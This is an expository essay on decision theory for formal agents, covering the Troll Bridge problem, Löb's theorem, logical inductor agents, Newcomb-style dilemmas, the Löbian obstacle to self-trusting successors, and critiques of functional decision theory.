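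Let P be the statement "if A() crosses, then U() = −10".

1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA therefore proves both that crossing pays 10 and that it pays −10.
3. An agent that crosses can't get both payoffs, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
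5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can follow this reasoning from the code of the two programs, so it proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing pays 10. The agent has proved that crossing leads to destruction, and it wades.

A reader of the post put the argument in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up.

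In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves both the sensible conditional about the $10 and the absurd one. In Troll Bridge, it proves only the absurd one, so searching in a different order wouldn't help.

This version of the problem is fair in the sense used earlier, because every agent that crosses gets the same payoff. A program that always crosses gets 10. That doesn't contradict the theorem that modal UDT matches any rival on a provably fair problem, since the theorem applies only if UDT's proof system can prove what the rival gets, and PA can't prove that crossing yields 10. An agent that searched for proofs in PA+1 could prove it and would cross, but a troll that tested the consistency of PA+1 would keep that agent from crossing too.

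Eisenstat first presented the problem without a troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length could separate the real consequences of an action from spurious ones. On this view, if a short proof leads from "the agent crosses" to an explosion, and only a much longer one leads to a safe crossing, then crossing would really cause an explosion. Eisenstat gave his agent a search limit of *n* characters. The proof that crossing ends badly then needs only about log *n* characters, while any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than *n*, since the agent would otherwise find it and cross. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version, which Eisenstat refuted with another counterexample.

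The agent's choice to wade is understandable, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which the agent can't prove. Its certainty that crossing would cause an explosion is surprising, since we would expect it to be unsure. It also reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat locates the fault in the second step, which infers from the agent's crossing that its proof search succeeded. The search causes the crossing, so the inference runs backwards from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it isn't how we reason when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed. The "do" operator prevents this kind of inference in a causal graph, but Eisenstat says we don't yet have a good equivalent for logic.

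The mistake resembles evidential agents' mistake in the smoking lesion problem. An inconsistency in the agent's logic would make it cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a symptom of the inconsistency. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he finds the usual version unsatisfying.

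### An agent that weighs the risk

The proof-based agent's refusal to cross is understandable, because it can't put a number on the risk. An agent with probabilities could decide that its logic is very likely to be consistent and take the chance. Probabilities do help with some Löbian problems. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that one Löbian obstacle to proving that an agent's properties will last over time doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners.

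In the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge, the agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It then follows these rules:

- If the probability that it crosses is 0, cross.
- If the probability that it wades is 0, wade.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and wade if they are equal.

The first two rules are a chicken rule stated in probabilities. They keep the agent from being certain of its own action, so it can condition on either action. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

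1. Suppose the agent's logic proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so it expects −10 from crossing. It expects 0 from wading.
3. It therefore didn't cross because of the expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the first rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so Q is true.
5. The logic can follow these steps, so it proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, it proves Q.
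6. The agent now expects −10 from crossing, and it wades.

Step 2 extends the argument from proofs to probabilities. The agent can have any degree of uncertainty about statements its logic neither proves nor disproves, but it becomes certain of what the logic proves.

This time the refusal looks like a plain mistake. If the agent assigned probability *c* to its crossing being for a good reason, crossing would be worth 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*), which is positive when *c* is above 1/2. If the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001, the agent should cross unless *c* was below about one in ten million. The agent wades anyway, without weighing the risk, because steps 1 to 5 don't depend on the size of the loss.

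Readers wondered how much depends on details of the agent's code, such as the arbitrary rule that it wades after a tie. Demski replies that if the agent crossed after a tie instead, one could change the troll to blow up the bridge in that case too, and the proof would work in the same way. The troll's general policy is to punish crossing unless the agent crosses because it is a good idea.

Random exploration counts as a bad reason to cross under that policy. If the troll punishes exploration, an exploring agent can't use its experiments to learn that deliberate crossing is safe, and a similar Löbian argument applies. *Troll Bridge* also claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor would eventually refuse to cross. Such an agent might cross successfully for years, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop.

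A simple learner that doesn't reason logically can also go wrong here. If it starts out pessimistic about the bridge, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll then blows up the bridge, which confirms its pessimism. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses every time and does well. Demski doesn't count this as a real case of Troll Bridge because the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs, whereas the Löbian argument applies whatever probability the agent gives to its own consistency.

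Simply dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski thinks are much more common than trolls.

### Loosening the link between proof and belief

The probabilistic argument assumes an agent that knows every consequence of its logic. A reader objected that a more limited agent might cross because it hadn't yet found the proof of Q, so the existence of a proof wouldn't be enough to justify the second step. One can restate the argument in terms of proofs the agent will find, but the standard form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover those. Demski answered that a bounded version of the theorem, like Critch's, should work instead. He admitted that this requires further assumptions, since a limited search might never find the right proof.

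*Passing Troll Bridge*, by the LessWrong user Diffractor, examines the Troll Bridge argument as it applies to logical inductors. In its version, crossing yields a payoff of 1, wading yields 0.5, and the troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, only if the agent was exploring. The outcome depends on how the inductor's market treats a statement once it has been proved.

Some inductors raise a statement's probability to 100% as soon as a proof appears. Diffractor concluded that an agent with one of these probably learns to refuse. The standard inductor adjusts its prices through trading, but even a wealthy trader who favoured crossing could not stop a proof from moving them. The standard rules limit a trader's bets by how much it could lose, and nobody can lose by buying shares in a proved statement, so even a poor trader can buy as many as it can name and overwhelm everybody else. A proof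 that crossing is disastrous would therefore make the agent believe it and wade, which is the step that the Löbian argument needs. Diffractor concluded, again tentatively, that this appears to let the agent settle on refusing.

Diffractor then changed the rules so that a trader's wealth also limits how many shares it can trade at once. A trader called the enforcer starts with a large fortune and bets that crossing will succeed. It begins buying when the price of success, given that the agent crosses, falls below 51 cents, and it will spend everything it has to keep the price from falling below 50.5 cents. The agent values wading at about 50 cents, so it keeps crossing. The enforcer usually makes money, because it pays about 51 cents for something worth a dollar unless the agent was exploring.

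Suppose a proof appeared that crossing was disastrous. The other traders could no longer overwhelm the enforcer, so the agent would disbelieve the proof and cross. The bridge would hold, and the proof's conclusion would be false. PA therefore can't prove that if crossing were provably disastrous, it would be disastrous, which is the premise Löb's theorem needs. No such proof turns up, so the agent never has to reject one.

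This result requires that the enforcer start with enough money and that news about past crossings not arrive in an order that favours the explosions. Diffractor also relied on a claim that seemed very likely but that the post doesn't prove, namely that a gambler with worse odds and much less money than another will almost never catch up. Even then, the agent crosses only with high probability.

The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor either, because a trader that raises its bets fast enough can exploit the delay between a proof and the change in price. Diffractor says that all the good properties proved for logical inductors still hold for the modified market, but calls the solution "horribly hacky".

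Demski objects to the approach on principle. If PA has proved a statement and its price is still 60 cents, anyone can make money by buying it. By every ordinary standard for good beliefs, the price should therefore rise, and the only reason to leave it alone is that the agent then makes better decisions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he calls the approach "worryingly unprincipled" for this reason, although he thinks it worth pursuing. The same objection applies to a reader's suggestion that the agent should treat itself as fallible and assign only a 99.9% chance to acting on what it has proved.

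Loosening the link also has a drawback in the five-and-ten problem. Diffractor objected to Garrabrant's example on the grounds that, once PA proved that the $10 pays $10, a small trader could overwhelm the rich trader betting against it. The new limit on trades prevents this. Presumably a rich trader could then keep an agent from taking the $10, just as the enforcer keeps it on the bridge, so the agent's choice would depend on which traders started out rich.

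### Whether refusing is a mistake

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory told Demski that the agent is right to treat PA's consistency as something its action controls, and that the problem is therefore unfair. One reader defended the agent by arguing that PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, so an agent that relies on PA can't either. The reader added that if the agent did something its source code provably excludes, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense PA's consistency does depend on what the agent does.

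Demski didn't find this absurd in itself, but he objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge will collapse, especially as the agent is certain only because it would be certain. He also pointed out that agents that reason this way do badly.

He compared the reasoning to a mistake in chess. Suppose you can force checkmate in four moves, starting by moving your queen into danger. You decide against it because you think that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. The mistake is judging the move by what it would reveal about you before working out where it leads.

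A reader replied that this might be sensible, because a player whose skill varies from day to day should be careful with plans that need skill after a few poor moves. Demski conceded the point, but still thought it crazy to call a move stupid only because you would play badly after it, if your only reason to expect bad play was that you had made a stupid move. He could see the proof-based agent's refusal as the sensible kind of caution, since such an agent never takes a risk unless something has gone wrong. The probabilistic agent could take a calculated risk, so its reasoning seems circular.

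Another commenter suggested that the agent's conditionals are correct for an outside observer. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent, however, is using the conditionals to decide whether to step onto the bridge. Demski agreed with this account, which seems the best explanation of what goes wrong. It counts against any theory in which an agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. Evidential agents do this by conditioning, and proof-based agents do it by looking for what their action implies.

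### Counterfactuals that a proof doesn't settle

Eisenstat offered Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that covers any theory in which "what would happen if I crossed" can differ from "what is true given that I cross". Demski resisted at first because nobody could say which counterfactuals were the right ones. He later realized that Eisenstat didn't think the theory had to specify them. The axioms of probability require, for example, that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, but they leave open how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise require only that an agent's counterfactuals be consistent with one another, and leave most of them to the agent.

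*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a minimal version. Write C(A|B) for "if B happened, A would happen". The main axiom is:

If C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.

An agent that thinks crossing would yield a utility of 10 can therefore test this by crossing. But a proof that crossing yields −10 doesn't force it to revise that estimate beforehand, because the axiom applies only if it crosses. So the Löbian argument fails at the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "expected utility won't lead the agent to cross".

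Demski rejects this version as too permissive because it allows an agent to keep two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He claims that someone could Dutch-book such an agent by offering it a series of bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. According to Demski, the same is true of any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, and Eisenstat came to agree.

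His own proposal is that the two kinds of expectation should match in real situations, without the agent calculating one from the other. Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. Now suppose, as the Löbian argument does, that PA has proved that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10, so in this imagined case the agent crosses and the bridge holds. The Löbian argument therefore fails, no proof that crossing yields −10 exists, and the two expectations never differ in reality.

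A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski answers that such a troll punishes every agent that doesn't decide as an evidential agent does. Evidential agents don't cross, so no agent should cross, and there is no longer a dilemma.

Demski had not built an agent of this kind. He hoped that the two expectations would converge with experience, because an agent that noticed a lasting difference between them would have a reason to cross and find out. That works only if the agent can tolerate a bad outcome from the experiment. One reader also doubted that separating the two kinds of reasoning would be enough. If the agent's counterfactual reasoning follows rules that resemble logic, a troll can test those rules for inconsistency, and the same argument applies again. Demski replied that very weak rules would avoid the problem, but he took the worry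 seriously. He accepted that his proposal might still fail with the wrong initial distribution of wealth among the traders. He was trying only to make crossing permissible for a rational agent, not to show that refusing is irrational.

### Inductor agents named after causal and evidential theory

We might expect a causal agent to cross if the problem is conditioning on one's own action. LICDT and LIEDT are causal and evidential agents built around logical inductors. Both occasionally explore by choosing at random. Otherwise, LIEDT takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action, while LICDT calculates each action's expected payoff given that it takes that action while exploring. A random choice shouldn't be correlated with anything else in the world, so whatever follows it ought to be its effect.

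LICDT wrongly refuses to cross a bridge whose troll punishes exploration, and it does so without relying on a Löbian proof. It judges crossing only by the rounds in which it explored, and the troll blew up the bridge in all of them.

Although LIEDT is evidential, it learns to two-box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. The predictor fills the box with probability *p*, the inductor's probability that the agent one-boxes. A full box is worth 10, and one-boxing costs 1. Since the inductor has access to *p*, it learns that one-boxing pays 10*p* − 1 on average and two-boxing pays 10*p*. The agent therefore learns to two-box and ends up with almost nothing, whereas a reliable one-boxer would get 9. Its choice isn't evidence about the prediction because it already knows how likely it was to make that choice, much as in the tickle defence.

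If the predictor instead knows the actual choice, one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0, and both agents one-box. LICDT does so because the predictor foresees even its random choices, so it learns from its experiments that the box is full when it one-boxes.

The surprising result for the causal agent comes in XOR Blackmail. There is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the agent 2. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent sends a letter asking for 1, but only if exactly one of these is true: the disaster has struck, or the agent will pay. Paying has no effect on the disaster. An agent that always refuses loses 0.02 on average, from the disasters alone. One that always pays loses 1.01 on average, because it gets a letter whenever there is no disaster.

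Evidential agents are supposed to pay, because paying would be evidence that there is no disaster, while causal agents are supposed to refuse. LICDT is a causal agent, but it learns to pay. In the rounds where it got a letter and explored, a disaster happened every time it refused and never when it paid, so paying appears to prevent disasters.

| | CDT as usually described | EDT as usually described | LICDT and LIEDT |
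|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb, predictor uses the agent's inductor** | Two-box | One-box | Two-box |
| **Newcomb, perfect predictor** | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| **XOR Blackmail, perfect predictor** | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

Only some of the entries in the last column have proofs. It is still a conjecture that, more broadly, the two agents behave alike unless the environment treats exploration differently from deliberate choice. But the proved cases show that an agent's formula can resemble a decision theory's and still lead to different choices. When philosophers say that EDT one-boxes, they assume that the agent's choice is still evidence about the prediction once the agent has accounted for everything it knows about itself. This assumption doesn't hold in general for a logical inductor, because it learns too much about its own habits.

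Changing how the agents explore can change their answers again. Suppose they follow the rule "if you are too sure what you will do, do something else", and disasters are much rarer than exploration. If the agent often paid, nearly all its letters would arrive in rounds where it was going to pay, so on seeing a letter it would be almost certain of paying, and the rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and rarely sends it a letter. The agent therefore does well, but only because its confidence that it will pay triggers the rule.

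In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the same rule makes the agent do badly. A perfect predictor shows it a full box only when it will one-box. After seeing enough full boxes, the agent becomes too sure that it will one-box, so the rule makes it take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, and from then on the agent sees only empty boxes.

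## Whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

The Löbian argument about whether an agent can trust its successor seems to work only against agents that rely on proof. A later Löbian argument, in Troll Bridge, works against agents that use probabilities as well.

Suppose an agent can build a successor to take over its decisions. The successor might run on a faster computer, or it might be the agent itself after a change to its own code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of others very like themselves, with similar goals, and called them "tiling" because the pattern repeats from one agent to the next. An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble building even its first successor, even though the two have the same goal and use the same proof system.

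### Why a proof-based agent can't approve its copy

Imagine an agent in charge of a reactor that stays cool as long as nobody touches the controls. The agent does something only if PA proves that the reactor will stay cool afterwards. It can build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent builds the successor only if PA proves that the reactor will stay cool in the successor's hands.
2. The agent can't foresee what the successor will do, because the successor will meet new situations and find new proofs. It therefore needs an argument that covers every action the successor might take.
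3. PA can prove from the successor's code that if the successor takes an action *b*, then PA proves that *b* is safe.
4. To conclude that the reactor will stay cool, the agent also needs PA to prove, for every *b*, "if PA proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this for a particular *b* only if it proves that *b* is safe. If it did so for every *b*, it would prove that every action is safe, even switching off the cooling.
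6. If PA proves only truths, the agent can't complete the argument, so it doesn't build the successor.

This is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could avoid it by checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but then it would have little use for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a theory of trust cover cases in which one agent can't predict what the other will do. They call this the Vingean Principle.

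The agent has no particular reason to doubt its successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that, even before the agent changes anything, it can't affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

### Weaker successors and other workarounds

The agent can build a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can prove that whatever T₂ proves is true, so it can complete step 4 for a successor that reasons in T₂. That successor can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀.

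The agent that uses T₀ can't build a successor in this way. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand generations, but each could prove less than the one before, which is a serious drawback for an agent that modifies itself to reason better.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular judgements that the second has already made, which is easier than vouching for every judgement it might make. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits, so the machine couldn't improve them.

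Löb's theorem can help an agent trust its successors, much as it helps two FairBots cooperate. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in a chain can quit, continue the chain or "explode". PA can sometimes prove that the chain will do well, because that claim follows from its own provability. But the proof depends on the order in which the agents consider their options. If PA were inconsistent, an agent would find a proof in favour of whatever it considered first. Little is lost if that option is quitting, but if it is exploding, the earlier agents would have to rule out an inconsistency in PA, which they can't do. The post concludes that such arguments don't seem to be a robust foundation for trust.

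### Armstrong's observation

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for systems that assign probabilities to statements, including statements about their own probabilities. The natural candidate replaces "P has a proof" with "P has a high probability", for example at least 90%:

If the system proves "if P has a probability of at least 90%, then P is true", then it proves P.

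Armstrong showed that the proposed theorem fails when P is "0 = 1". The system can prove that 0 ≠ 1 has a probability close to 1, and that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that "0 = 1" has a probability well below 90%. Since a false statement implies anything, the system also proves "if '0 = 1' has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1". The theorem would then require it to prove that 0 = 1, which it can refute.

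The corresponding argument doesn't work in PA because PA can't prove that "0 = 1" has no proof. The probabilistic system only needs an accurate belief that it assigns "0 = 1" a very low probability.

Löb's proof uses the fact that when PA proves a statement, it also proves that it has done so. A probabilistic system can't have equally exact information about its own probabilities, since a statement that refers to its own probability could then lead to a contradiction, as with the logical inductor's prices. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that can bound its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but can't determine them exactly. If it gives a statement a probability of 90%, it can be certain that the probability is above 89.99%, but not that it is at least 90%. This gap blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem.

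Two identical systems of this kind could trust each other's beliefs to within an arbitrarily small margin. But Christiano and colleagues had shown only that suitable probabilities exist, not how to compute them. Yudkowsky announced their work in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* and warned that it didn't yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would also require a version that a computer could run and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent using that version.

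*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a related idea, an estimator that revises its beliefs when someone presents it with an argument. To trust itself, the estimator should become more confident that a quantity is large when it learns that a good argument for this exists, even before it sees the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because a later argument can change the estimate, whereas a proof system is permanently committed to what it proves.

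### UDT agents that don't want to change themselves

Armstrong removed an obstacle, but he didn't prove that any agent would trust its successor. Demski and colleagues try to prove this for agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They apply this definition to a single agent making decisions at different times.

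Some of the agent's actions modify the agent itself, fixing what it will do in a later situation. Each of these is paired with an action that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The agent has a reason to modify itself only if fixing the later action is better than leaving the decision open.

Demski and colleagues assume that the problem is fair, meaning that two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour are equally good. It follows almost immediately that UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it.

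Demski and colleagues don't find UDT1.1's solution very satisfying, because it settles every later action in one calculation and the agent never has to trust a decision it can't foresee. They regard UDT1, which chooses a response to one observation at a time, as more promising.

UDT1 sometimes has a reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows each time which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its second press will be red, it expects to get more by pressing red the first time. But if it could also set its second press in advance by modifying itself, it would choose green for both and guarantee the $10.

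One theorem avoids such problems by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action. Under this assumption, UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent already trusts its own decisions.

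### What the better theorem assumes

Their main result for UDT1 has the agent reason about its own decision rule. It needs five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification fixes exactly one action in another situation, and that action can't itself be a modification.
- **Fairness.** Fixing a later action is worth exactly as much as taking the harmless double would be if the agent were going to take that later action anyway.
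- **Faith in maximising.** The agent expects at least as much from letting its later self pick the best action as from the best action it could name now.
- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of present and later actions.
- **Self-knowledge.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT1, although it needn't know what UDT1 will recommend.

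Fairness implies that a modification is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary present action and a later action. Faith in maximising implies that the agent loses nothing by leaving the later action to a rule that looks for the best combination. Coordination implies that UDT1 would pick the same later action as that rule. Since the agent knows it will follow UDT1, some ordinary present action is at least as good as the modification.

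Faith in maximising is a demanding assumption. Suppose the agent values two later actions at 10 and 5 and is only 90% sure that its rule will pick the better one. It expects 9.5 from leaving the choice open and 10 from committing now to the better action, so it would rather modify itself. To avoid this, the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

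The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' framework could make these consistent, but it is infeasible to compute. An appendix gives another version of the theorem with a different coordination assumption, which is that learning any one of the agent's other actions never changes which action it thinks is best.

Even with all these assumptions, the theorems show only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself. If modifying itself and leaving itself alone are equally good, it might do either. Demski and colleagues describe the results as "mathematical sketches". The proofs are short and follow from the stated assumptions, but the paper doesn't construct an agent that satisfies those assumptions with limited computing power.

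They also have no theorem for logical inductors, whose earliest beliefs are a poor basis for updateless choice. They want the agent to use what it later works out unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, the agent sees some practice tosses, and it may be asked to pay $10 for the chance of $100. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should estimate the bias and pay if the probability of being asked to pay is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay.

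It isn't clear how to treat a calculation as an observation in this way. The natural choice is to count the inductor's complete list of beliefs as its observation, but a statement of that list is far longer than any statement to which the inductor has assigned a probability. Eisenstat has an unpublished method for assigning probabilities to such statements, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a theorem. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (abramdemski, 2025) describes Garrabrant's later suggestion to improve the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. The suggestion seemed likely to lead to a proof, but abramdemski didn't seriously work it out for some time.

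### How far the original obstacle reaches

The Löbian obstacle applies to an agent that won't act until it has proved, in its own proof system, that everything its successor might prove is true. Few agents need such a proof. People make plans that depend on their later judgement without proving it will be sound. Programmers prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program.

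*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents don't maximise utility. It adds that even an agent that relies on proof must assume a prior distribution over environments, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations. This is a good reason to doubt that real agents would insist on proof, but *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* showed that the obstacle isn't confined to formal arithmetic.

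Proof still has some value when an agent expects to modify itself many times. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, a billion changes would lead to about a thousand disasters. An agent that accepts small risks needs some reason to think they won't add up, and the theorems for UDT don't provide one, because their formalism treats every modification as certain to work.

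Probabilities don't remove every difficulty with self-reference either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an agent that must verify a proposed modification before adopting it. Because a program can refer to its own code, someone can write a modification whose behaviour depends on that code and defeats the verification. The paper argues that better statistical measures can't solve this problem, and that the proposals must be restricted to a finite set and the computation used to evaluate them limited. Demski and colleagues' main theorem also restricts modifications, allowing each to fix only one later action. They expect that future theorems can relax this limit considerably but not remove it, at least for agents that learn from experience, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

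## When a formal result supports a claim about other agents

The theorems about self-trust apply to any agent that meets their assumptions, but nobody has built such an agent. Other formal results are also limited in scope. A theorem about FairBot, for example, is certain but covers only FairBot. Drawing a conclusion about people, companies or working software requires further premises, and these are usually the doubtful part of the argument.

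### Three kinds of result

Some results show that an agent with a certain behaviour exists. Examples are McAllister's module for Dai's game and the proof that two FairBots cooperate. Such a result refutes the claim that no agent could behave that way, but it gives no reason to expect the behaviour from an agent built for other purposes. Agents that do the opposite of FairBot also exist, since two copies of CupodBot defect.

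Other results cover every agent in a class. Critch proved that any two G-fair programs cooperate once their search limits are large enough. To use this result to predict what a particular program will do, one has to check that the program belongs to the class. Reading the code may be enough for a short program, but a person has no code to read, so the claim that a person belongs to the class is empirical, and the theorem is not evidence for it.

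A proof can also show that no agent in a class can do something. Oesterheld, Skalse and colleagues proved a result of this kind for value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and come to favour the actions with the highest estimates. Such a learner can't settle on a policy unless the policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is optimal given that it follows that policy.

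Suppose a predictor fills box B with a probability equal to the learner's own probability of one-boxing. A learner that always one-boxed would always find the box full, and taking both boxes would then pay $1,000 more. Always one-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, so the learner can't settle on it, although no other policy earns as much.

Such a proof lets a designer stop searching the class, but an agent outside the class may be easy to write. For example, no modal agent can win both of the button games described earlier, but an ordinary program can do so by recognising each game's source code and pressing the button that the game rewards. PA can prove what this program does in each game.

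### Turning a situation into a formal problem

Slepnev once said that a decision theory should have two parts: a verbal procedure for translating descriptions of real problems into a formal structure, and a mathematical algorithm that takes this structure and returns a decision. Theorems concern only the algorithm, so if the translation is wrong, the theorem is still true, but it is about a different problem.

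Slepnev's slides include the example of an absent-minded driver who must go straight on at one intersection and turn off at the next. The two look identical, and the driver can't remember which one this is. A deterministic driver does the same thing at both and never gets home. Slepnev changes the problem slightly by letting the driver see a coin toss at each intersection. A driver who goes straight on after heads and turns off after tails then gets home with probability 1/4. This is the best available policy in the version with coins, but a driver without a coin or something like it can't use it.

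A translation can also describe an agent that couldn't be following the theory. Philosophers ask what each theory advises in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion gives some people an urge to smoke. One LessWrong commenter objected that a decision procedure with a built-in tendency to smoke is not FDT, and that it is nonsense to ask what a fully specified algorithm would do if it had the lesion. Researchers could still look for a theory that handles uncertainty about one's own tendencies, which people face all the time.

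The right formal structure is also unsettled. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* includes among its open questions how to define "decision problem" well and whether any theorem shows that the post's agent is optimal. The theorem about modal UDT answers a version of the optimality question, but only for fair problems.

Fairness can be defined exactly within a world program, but people can disagree about which problems are fair outside one. Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does and would do in it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that this definition relies on a peculiar reading of "depends", tailored to FDT. A causal theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz sees no neutral standard by which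 FDT always does better than its rivals on fair problems.

The theorems also assume that the agent finds the relevant proofs, either because it has an oracle or because its search limit is above some threshold. If we don't know the threshold, we can't use the theorem to predict what a program with a particular limit will do. In the five-and-ten problem, a longer search can lead to a worse choice, so we also can't assume that a real agent behaves like a slightly weaker version of the ideal one.

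### Which function an agent computes

A world program refers to the agent by name, but people and predictors have no such labels. Anyone who applies FDT to them must therefore decide which function the agent computes and whether the predictor's behaviour depends on it.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks there is often no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators compute different functions. If people there read the sign the opposite way, the calculators compute the same function in different notations. The physical device is the same in both cases. A predictor's simulation might likewise count as a copy of the agent's algorithm under one reading of its symbols but not under another, and FDT's advice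 would change with the reading.

MacAskill adds that if we interpret processes permissively enough, we might find the agent's algorithm almost anywhere. If some process in the US economy happened to match it, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that one can translate between their states without losing anything relevant. If an agent says "two-box" and its simulation says "deux boîtes", the agent should compare that outcome with the one in which they say "one-box" and "une boîte". This answer works well when the problem makes one translation the natural choice, as it does here, but it helps less with accidental matches like the one in the economy. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account of computation must exclude such matches. He thinks we need that account anyway, for example to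 say whether an organism is suffering, if suffering depends on what the organism computes. Even if he is right that other questions require such an account, FDT still lacks one.

Schwarz also objects that if the agent has to suppose that FDT recommends an option, the supposition covers every FDT agent throughout history. In his example, someone deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make life miserable. Their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a causal agent in the same position has none and lives a better life. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem can hold fixed what FDT recommends in others. If it can't, FDT might recommend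 an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Some predictors don't represent the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who predicts from nationality, having noticed that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a predictor doesn't have to use the same function as the agent. If she takes the agent's function as an input and analyses it, her prediction will still be correlated with the agent's choice. This argument covers a predictor who studies how the agent reasons, but not MacAskill's, who uses only nationality.

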